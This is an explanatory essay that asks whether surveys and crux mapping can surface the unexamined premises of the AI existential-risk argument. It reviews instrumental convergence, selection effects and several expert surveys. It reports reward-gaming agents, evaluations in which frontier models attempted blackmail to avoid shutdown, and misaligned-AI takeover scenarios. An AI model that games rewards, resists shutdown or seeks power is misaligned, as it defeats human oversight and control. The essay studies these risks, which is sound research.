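# Can Surveys and Crux Mapping Reveal the Assumptions AI Safety Researchers Share?

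## What is a shared, unexamined assumption in AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Much of the concern rests on the argument that people may soon build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero.

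Researchers have surveyed AI experts and brought people worried about AI risk together with sceptics to find out what their disagreement depends on. These exercises are well suited to showing where people differ, but it is less clear that they can show what all sides take for granted. An assumption, or premise, is a claim that an argument needs to reach its conclusion, whether or not anyone states it. It is shared if nearly everyone in a given group accepts it, and unexamined if they accept it without having stated it and tested it against objections.

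### The argument, premise by premise

A leading version of the argument, with six premises, comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The short labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), where the philosopher David Thorstad uses them to pick out the premises he doubts.

1. Possibility: by 2070 it becomes feasible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them.
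2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as a yardstick.
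5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six hold is the product of their conditional probabilities. Six premises at 60% each, for instance, give just under 5%. His own estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

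Premises 3 to 5 are about systems that pursue goals. Carlsmith calls a system agentic, loosely, if it pursues objectives with the help of a model of the world, as a traveller does when booking a flight and getting up early to pack. Others call much the same property goal-directedness, a term that covers very different systems. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) places a thermostat at one end of a spectrum and, towards the other, utility maximisers, which always take whichever action best serves a single ranking of outcomes. A maximiser usually has a reason to control anything that affects its goal. Between them, Grace imagines a machine made of a vast number of if-then rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to get houses tidy. Businesses might well prefer this kind of machine, and the argument is much weaker if they do.

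The orthogonality thesis counters the objection to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be wise enough to want good things. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that an arbitrary goal would be easy to build in. People who cite orthogonality as a forecast about real systems are therefore making a stronger claim than he defended.

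Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophers' review of the debate, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would still help it hire research assistants or pay for computing. Premises 3 and 4 rely heavily on instrumental convergence, because if power helps with almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not help.

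### Four states of a premise

The premises of this argument vary widely in status. A premise can be disputed, agreed on and tested, agreed on and stated but untested, or agreed on but unstated, and its status depends on the group and the date.

Everyone who follows the debate knows that one premise of the argument is contested, the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad points out that the usual case for it starts from the fact that power would help an agent reach its goals, which is far from showing that the agent will pursue power no matter what it has to sacrifice. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. An agent with one overriding goal might rob the bank. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) had already identified this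 dependence, arguing that Bostrom's replies to critics assume an AI could have final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. There are theorems on power-seeking, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which still finds the overall worry serious, concedes that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is a convergent goal.

Few people dispute that training can give a system goals its designers did not want, and researchers have observed it. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect points instead of trying to win the race. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, who rejects the argument, has no doubt that such failures will occur to some degree and that some will go undetected. The premise is therefore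 widely accepted and has been tested. But the experiments Thorstad cites date from 2017 to 2022, and many involve very simple systems, so they show that the failure occurs but not how far it goes in capable systems.

In 2023, the weaker claim that AI systems will seek power at all was an agreed premise that people had stated but not tested. Field describes instrumental convergence as broadly accepted among safety researchers. Yet *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the conceptual case for power-seeking as strong and the empirical evidence as weak, with no convincing example of a real-world system seeking power. Testing has since begun. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, an essay from early 2026, cites laboratory evaluations in which almost all frontier models were willing to attempt blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It is unclear whether these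 staged scenarios predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but the premise no longer rests on conceptual arguments alone.

It is hard to give an example of an assumption that is shared but unstated, because giving the example states it. Grace describes a good former case. Introductions to AI risk often begin by saying that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and conclude that something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace observes that anyone who reasons this way claims or assumes that a machine only has to surpass the intelligence of an individual human. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people have discovered and shared, so we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than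 one person to outdo a society.

Two details complicate the example. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so stating the premise openly may make little difference to the conclusion. Carlsmith had also raised almost the same doubt in a 2021 footnote, thanking Grace, among others, for discussion, so some researchers had considered the premise even though the popular introductions left it out.

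### Why insiders miss them

People can overlook that a premise is untested when it has a name, a standard definition and a decade of citations, because familiarity is easy to mistake for support. Instrumental convergence is an example. Bostrom's statement of it has two parts: certain means would help with many goals, and so many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad quotes three later papers whose definitions keep only the first part. The conclusion still depends on the second, but a reader who learns the term from one of those papers may never notice that this step needs defending.

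An unstated premise is even harder to notice, because nobody has stated it for others to object to. Insiders may know that such premises exist without being able to list them. In the comments on *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* on the LessWrong forum, one participant recommends someone else's shorter version of the argument, then asks whether anybody would rewrite that version without its "in-group jargon and tacit assumptions".

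Social pressure also makes shared assumptions harder to examine. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, a sceptic found the people at AI risk events friendly and sincere, but came away feeling that doubt counted there as a limit of one's own imagination. This is one person's impression, but it fits the philosopher Helen Longino's more general account of science. As Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* summarises it, mixed communities are better at recognising and revising their background assumptions because their members do not all start from the same ones.

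Outsiders who look for the field's assumptions have blind spots too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI in search of tacit assumptions. They found that almost none discussed the material, institutional and economic conditions that out-of-control AI would require, such as investment and access to chips. This omission is striking, but leaving a subject out does not necessarily mean assuming something about it. The finding also fits Carlsmith's report badly, since one of his six premises is about incentives and he discusses competition and the number of actors at length. Bareis et al. were looking for journal papers rather than reports like his, and searched two academic databases, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

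### The tools

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics who work on machine learning. In the main part of the questionnaire, respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that people can always switch off AI systems that behave badly, which safety researchers rated 1.29 on average and academics 2.93. To write the statements, Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI risk from 42 transcripts of another researcher's interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. The survey gives a clear comparison of views, but only on the topics those nine statements cover.

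A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. For example, if a sceptic is relaxed about AI because of the off switch, but would worry if they learned it would fail, then the claim that the switch works is a crux for them. Many heated disagreements are not about cruxes. Two people can argue about whether machines could be conscious without either needing to change their view of the risk, because the argument from power-seeking does not require consciousness. A correlation in a survey does not establish a crux either. In Field's data, people who trust the off switch also tend to think the risks are overstated, but neither belief necessarily depends on the other.

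A crux map is a diagram or list of the claims on which positions in a debate depend, with the links between them. Carlsmith's six premises form a simple one, in which the conclusion depends on every premise. Other arguments branch. In Grace's outline, three separate reasons support the claim that advanced systems will be goal-directed: such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and there may be pressure on partly goal-directed systems to become more so. A good map shows that someone who rejects one of these reasons can still accept the claim because of the others.

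In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together and agree in advance what evidence would change each side's mind. There was no such agreement when Thorstad, to show that language models understand more than simple game-playing agents do, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A defender of the argument can answer that a model's words are poor evidence of what it would do. The 2023 review of the evidence had already made the same point in the other direction, warning that models might express a desire for power merely because their training text contains similar passages. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on a test of behaviour, neither could have dismissed the result so easily.

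### Recording, correcting, surfacing

Any of these methods can produce three kinds of result. A method *records* a known disagreement when it measures a split that participants could have described beforehand. Field's main finding was such a split, with one cluster of experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. A method *corrects* a mistaken picture when it shows people that they were wrong about what their colleagues believe. For example, most safety researchers might privately doubt premise 5 while each assumes the rest are sure of it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A survey that collected both their own views and their guesses about others' views would expose the error. A method *surfaces* a premise when it brings out something that the group's reasoning needed and nearly all its members accepted, but none had stated.

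Surfacing an unexamined assumption is a hard standard to meet. Grace's point about individual intelligence narrowly misses it because Carlsmith had already touched on the point in a footnote. Grace's point also came from one person writing down objections, without a survey or crux map. Judging such a claim requires checking what the group had already written.

High agreement in a survey cannot replace that checking or show that a premise is true. People can converge because they share a teacher or a bias, or because people who reject a premise never join the field. This selection effect is a concern in AI safety, since people who find the argument for catastrophe unconvincing have less reason to become safety researchers. Field's survey included about ten safety researchers at most, most of whom had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge. They were nearly unanimous about the off switch,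 but we can't tell from their average of 1.29 whether this reflects good arguments or common recruitment.

Some shared premises have also become less secure over time. Proponents of the classic argument expected AI systems to become stronger maximisers as their reasoning improved. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, language models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation became excellent reasoners without appearing to be maximisers of any kind, largely because they learned by imitating people. Systems that learn in some other way might still confirm the old expectation, but it is now contested.

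Agreement does not show that a premise is unexamined, either. Experimenters have tested the claim that training can go wrong, and people agree with it for that reason, but the same "strongly agree" on a survey could also reflect a belief nobody has questioned. Respondents can even give the same answer without sharing a premise. Two researchers may both accept that future AI systems will have goals, while one pictures a utility maximiser and the other a machine that tidies houses.

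## What do surveys find AI safety researchers agree on, and who disagrees?

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, surveyed people about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The 59 attendees who allowed their answers to be published largely agreed about where the field should put more effort, but differed greatly on how much danger there is.

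### The 2026 Summit survey

The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. Some of that spread comes from different readings of the question. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent put most of their probability on wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another would not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

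The organisers used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2033. Answers were closer together here, ranging from 2027 to 2045, and 73% of respondents named 2035 or earlier. Several said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work.

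Respondents agreed most clearly that the field should put more effort into AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more effort on this risk. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves take power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less.

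The organisers also listed points of broad consensus:

- The field is short of talented people, not money.
- Companies' current safety frameworks and tests are necessary but not enough without stronger governance, independent oversight and transparency.
- Risks from AI that does what its owners want, such as concentration of power, could matter as much as alignment and deserve far more attention.
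- Being ready for several possible futures matters more than predicting which will arrive.
- Developers are shaping the character of AI systems now, mostly without much reflection.

This list came from themes in attendees' memos, not from a vote. A language model drafted most of the write-up, and the organisers then checked it. How well alignment is going remained an open question, as did whether handing alignment research to AI systems is a real plan or merely a hope.

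Nearly everything on the list is a judgement about where to spend effort. The organisers did not ask attendees to rate the premises behind those judgements, whereas *Community polls on alignment controversies II* collected ratings of individual statements from 15 alignment researchers the same year. Readers can only tentatively infer people's premises from their priorities. Worrying about AI-enabled takeover means supposing that a few people could keep very capable systems obedient for long enough to entrench themselves. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard would expect the would-be dictators to lose control too. A person can still work on both dangers without contradiction, because they may be unsure which is coming. But the answers don't show whether the 43 people who asked for more work on human takeover had thought carefully about the assumption that a few people could keep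 control, or had never noticed it.

### The dispute over the sample

The write-up described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities. A commenter objected that the attendees came heavily from one cluster of opinion, centred on organisations around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an office building in Oxford. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. They complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in the cluster, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. Several widely read memos had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then ranked first.

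An organiser replied that choosing people this way was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser accepted that some attendees had answered after seeing the memos and the agenda, but thought that many had probably answered earlier and that many had already thought about how the field divides its effort. The organisers had also soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks of aligned AI ranked well, while some of the organisers' initial picks did not.

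Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because other groups care about existential risk as well. The commenter named five:

- the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit known for its pessimism about AI
- the Pause AI campaign
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how AI systems interact with each other and with society
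- Anthropic, the AI developer

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The attendee suggested that a better test of diversity would be whether the few people in each group who most strongly oppose the consensus were invited.

The organisers could check whether the memos changed people's answers by comparing replies that arrived before and after the reading list went out. The organiser did not have the full data. The votes are weak evidence because people invited from one cluster would probably vote for that cluster's ideas. The complaint about invitations is more serious because no analysis of the 59 replies can recover the views of people who were not there.

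Risk estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, which is too wide to suggest an echo chamber. But nobody went below 5%, and answers that low are common outside the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from advanced AI. So at least half of those researchers were at or below the lowest estimate at the summit. The two questions differ in wording and scope, so the comparison is rough.

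The mix of respondents can strongly affect a survey's results. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk replied to two questions. They had been contacted at MIRI (where Rob Bensinger worked), OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university centres. Respondents estimated how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ran from about 2% to 98%. In a comment on a companion post, *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a reader calculated that the median answer to the first question was 80% among people who said they worked at MIRI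 and 10% among those who named another employer. Only five respondents named MIRI, so a few more replies from its staff would have noticeably changed the overall median.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to the first question. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger attributed the gap partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also took it as a reason to doubt the original prediction.

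The optional comments came closer to revealing a premise. One respondent wrote that human preferences might be so incoherent that there was never any "robust win available", and that an AI could only push them towards something arbitrary and then satisfy the result. Another asked whether what people "wanted" meant their present values or the values they would hold after reflection. Both comments challenge the second question's assumption that people's intentions are definite enough for a machine to fulfil or violate. This doubt was not new, as safety researchers already had a term, coherent extrapolated volition, for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. But the percentages alone would not have shown that respondents had the doubt in mind when they answered.

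### How recruitment produces agreement

The dispute over the summit is an instance of a general problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people seriously consider working on AI safety, and that the case for doing so depends on a premise that 400 of them accept and 600 reject. Of those who accept it, 10% join the field. Of those who reject it, 1% join anyway, perhaps because they enjoy the technical problems. The field then has 46 people, 40 of whom accept the premise. Agreement is 87% inside the field but only 40% among everyone who considered the premise, even though nobody heard a new argument or changed their mind.

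The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Among the original 1,000, the odds of accepting the premise are 400 to 600, or 2 to 3. People who accept it are ten times as likely to join, so the odds among members are 20 to 3, or 87%. Any later filter multiplies the odds again. If members who accept the premise are also twice as likely to attend a meeting and fill in its survey, the odds among respondents are 40 to 3, so 93% of them accept it.

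A researcher who knows only that 87% of those who joined the field accept the premise cannot infer that 40% of the original 1,000 people did. The figure would also be 87% if 870 of the 1,000 had accepted the premise and everyone had been equally likely to join. The minority is even easier to overlook when few people respond. If 38% of the 46 who joined answered a questionnaire, as in 2021, there would be about 17 replies, with perhaps two from people who reject the premise, and those two could easily be dismissed as misreadings.

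None of this makes the premise false. Vaccine researchers nearly all agree that vaccines work, partly because few doubters enter the field, but that is no reason to distrust vaccines. Outsiders can read the trials. An AI safety premise that rests mainly on conceptual argument has no equivalent evidence, so people may rely instead on how many researchers accept it, even though the argument had already persuaded those researchers before they entered the field.

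The filter also acts on more than one belief at a time. One commenter on the 2026 survey pointed out that people who expect AGI to be very far off have less reason to become safety leaders, which would make the survey's AGI dates look more certain than they are. The commenter added that people worried about present-day harms from AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Interviews have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, meant to find out which views in the field are consensus and which are fringe, on the grounds that many opinions exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Interviews are a good way to find unstated premises, which are unlikely to appear in papers, but everyone interviewed was already at least somewhat persuaded of the risk, and MIRI's view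 was missing.

### What machine learning researchers think

Field's survey aimed to find out what the filter removed by asking people it had kept out. Most of the 1,090 people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and fellows of the ERA programme in Cambridge, where most of the safety researchers came from. Two thirds of the 111 who replied were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

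The nine statements began as objections that AI researchers raised in 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed them about the standard arguments for existential risk. Using objections helps reveal shared premises, because safety researchers writing their own questionnaire might never have thought to ask a question whose answer is obvious to most of them, such as whether people can simply switch off a badly behaved AI.

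The table gives each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The largest gaps between safety researchers and academics come first.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
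| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

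In Field's data, people who think AIs will be tools without goals also tend to think that the risks are overstated, expect an off switch to work, and want AGI sooner. This is the "controllable tool" cluster. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tend to expect self-preservation to emerge and to be concerned about catastrophe.

Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths, so it seems that only seven of the ten safety researchers in the sample rated the statements. If so, their average of 1.29 on the off switch means that at least five of the seven chose "strongly disagree". With so few people, a gap of a third of a point is weak evidence of a real difference, but gaps of more than a point are harder to dismiss.

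Insiders accept these claims more firmly than outsiders reject them. Academics average 2.93 on the off-switch question, almost exactly the midpoint, and 35% of all respondents agree that an off switch will always work. A premise can therefore be contested outside the field because outsiders are divided on it, even if most of them don't oppose it.

The most surprising row is the one on self-preservation, which shows almost no gap between the groups. It is the questionnaire's closest item to instrumental convergence, which safety researchers broadly accept. Safety researchers average 3.71, between neutral and agreement, and academics average slightly less. The wording may explain part of this. Someone can accept one part of Bostrom's thesis, that staying switched on would help with almost any goal, and still doubt the other, that AI systems would therefore try to stay on. The full statement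 said that such a drive would "spontaneously emerge". Still, on these numbers, safety researchers are not certain about self-preservation, and machine learning academics do not deny it. The sharp disagreements are about how near AGI is and whether people could stop it.

### Unfamiliarity and rejection

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, rising to 70% among academics, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low. Some of this unfamiliarity is with the name rather than the idea. Empirical risk minimisation is a standard idea in machine learning theory, but 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the term, and some of them probably use the idea at work without knowing its name.

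Respondents who have never encountered a premise have not rejected it, and many seem to accept something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed while having little or no familiarity with the concept. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think people could always turn AI off, with a correlation of -0.30. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

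Selection could explain these figures just as well, if people who find an argument plausible when they first hear it read more about it and learn its vocabulary, while others stop reading. The correlation of -0.30 is also modest, and leaves about nine tenths of the variation in views on the off switch unexplained.

One part of the survey could in principle separate the two explanations. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages gave warnings of different kinds, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the dangers of misaligned AI. The fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have shifted opinion. There was a slight trend towards more concern, but no statistically significant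 effect. This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading does not make someone familiar with a literature.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts correctly concludes from this that worried respondents did not drive the headline figure. The result also suggests that people who have barely considered the argument do not dismiss it when asked, but it is unclear what their numbers mean. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that most machine learning researchers have no real probability of an AI catastrophe in mind. On this account, they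 set speculative hypotheses aside without assigning them odds, and they make up a percentage on the spot when a survey requires one.

Some people neither accept nor reject a claim because they have never considered it, and most questionnaires have no option for this. Knowing who has never considered a claim helps in finding unexamined premises. If most of the people best placed to criticise instrumental convergence have not examined it, agreement about it within the field has been tested less than the number of papers on it would suggest.

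Field's unfamiliarity explanation applies the reasoning of the "deficit model" to AI researchers. That model, which sociologists of science have long criticised, blames public mistrust of a technology on ignorance and so assumes that explaining it better will bring people round. Somewhat ironically, UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on a very large survey of AI researchers, found that they tend to hold this view of the public. Field's explanation could still be correct, since some people do lack information, but it should be tested like any other explanation.

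### AI researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account of that survey. In June and July 2024, the research team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server, and analysed 4,260 responses. Several questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public, which let the team compare AI researchers with the public. The comparison is approximate because the AI researchers came from 92 countries, though those working in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

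Researchers were far more positive about AI than the public, with 87% of researchers thinking its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three from a list of possible negative effects.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while existential risk made up 3.4%. They present this as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term dangers in AI safety. The result shows that existential risk is not most AI researchers' biggest worry, but not that they think the argument for it is wrong. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance may reasonably worry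 most about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% figure also depends on how the answers were categorized. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately, and adding them to existential risk gives at most about 10%.

Just over half (51%) of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. Those who agreed were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). At the Summit, by contrast, every respondent named a year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and none chose a year after 2045.

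Both surveys of outsiders have selection problems, which may bias their results in different directions. Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and sceptics less likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one such refusal in the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions and judging that many took an existential-risk perspective. The response rate for the UCL survey depends on what one counts. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the 4,260 people in the final analysis, and compares this unfavourably with its own 15%. On either figure, more than nine in ten of the researchers invited are missing.

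The answers on timing are probably out of date too. AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021, and researchers who said in 2024 that AGI was too distant to worry about may have changed their minds.

### Settled inside, contested outside

Two premises appear settled among safety researchers but contested elsewhere. The first is that AGI is close enough to plan for. Everyone at the Summit gave a date within about twenty years, and the safety researchers in Field's sample mostly rejected the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42% of all respondents agreed with. The second is that people could not rely on switching off a dangerous system. The evidence for this comes from the same seven people, but their answers were nearly unanimous.

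Power-seeking, the premise that critics such as Thorstad attack most, fits the pattern less neatly. Safety researchers were lukewarm about self-preservation drives, and academics were only slightly more so. The size of the risk does not fit either, since insiders' estimates range from 5% to 95%. Some claims that might seem distinctive of safety researchers are also popular outside the field. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time.

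A survey of insiders alone could not have picked out the statement about the off switch as important. If everyone in a group accepts a premise, they all answer a question about it the same way, and the analyst has no reason to look at it further. More probably, nobody asks the question. This statement was on the questionnaire only because sceptics had raised it in interviews, and the insiders' average of 1.29 is interesting only in comparison with the outsiders' 2.93.

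This method finds premises on which the two groups differ, but researchers have already examined some of them. Safety researchers have argued about off switches for years and have explicit reasons for distrusting them, so a well-read insider could have described that disagreement before Field recorded it. The method also cannot detect a premise that both groups accept, because their answers would not differ and no sceptic in the interviews would object.

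Comparing safety researchers with other AI researchers would probably miss an assumption that both groups share, so finding one requires a third group. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of AI researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Selection would produce this near-unanimity among researchers, because people rarely spend a career on a technology they expect to do no good.

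## Can a questionnaire reveal an assumption its authors share?

Field drew on sceptics' objections to write the survey's statements. But when a questionnaire's authors share a premise with its respondents, they may never ask about it, assume it in the wording of a question about something else, or drop it because everyone agrees.

### How a premise escapes

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran polls on disputed statements about alignment, including several about suffering or what an AI should value. In the comments on the July round, published as *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), one voter asked for a question on whether people are moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. The answer could change how a vote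 should be interpreted, since a moral realist may hope that a very intelligent AI would discover those truths for itself. The voter could name the missing question because moral realism is a famous dispute, but nobody would have noticed the lack of a question about something all the voters believed.

Even when someone thinks of a question that most people would answer the same way, they have a reason to leave it out. CaML looked for statements on which people's intuitions differ, which is a sensible use of a short poll. If a yes-or-no question splits respondents evenly, each answer carries one bit of information, but if 98% say yes, the average answer carries about a seventh of a bit. Someone with room for fifteen statements will naturally choose ones they expect to divide people. The polls did include one popular statement, that compassion should be among the characteristics alignment promotes.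 It had the highest agreement of all, at 89%, and few voters explained why they agreed.

A premise in the wording is harder to avoid, because respondents have to go along with it to answer. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts told those forecasting when machines would outdo people at every task to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their forecasts leave out a world war or a severe pandemic, and arguably a disaster caused by AI itself. A respondent who thought such a disruption likely had no way to say so. The instruction also leaves it unclear whether a government ban or an agreed pause on AI research would count. The question does include the instruction, but people who quote only the resulting year leave it out.

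The same survey also built an assumption into the form of its answers. It asked half the respondents how many years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. This assumes that the chance will one day reach 90%, so someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the milestone never happens cannot truthfully give a number of years for 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that this half's median answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps as the nearest thing to "never".

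The other half estimated the chance that a milestone would arrive by a given year, and could answer 0%. In this format, the 50% date for machines that outdo people at every task was 34 years away, compared with 17 years in the first format. The lack of a way to answer "never" in the first format probably explains only part of the gap, because the years or percentages printed in a question may themselves influence the answers.

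Before launching the survey, AI Impacts asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered. This is a good way to catch ambiguous wording, but test respondents who accept a premise have no reason to mention it. AI Impacts also keeps the questions almost identical between editions to measure changes in opinion, so it cannot remove a premise without breaking the comparison.

### Every task or every occupation

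Varying the wording can expose a premise that pre-testing misses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2023 survey, describes two questions about when machines will outperform humans. One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

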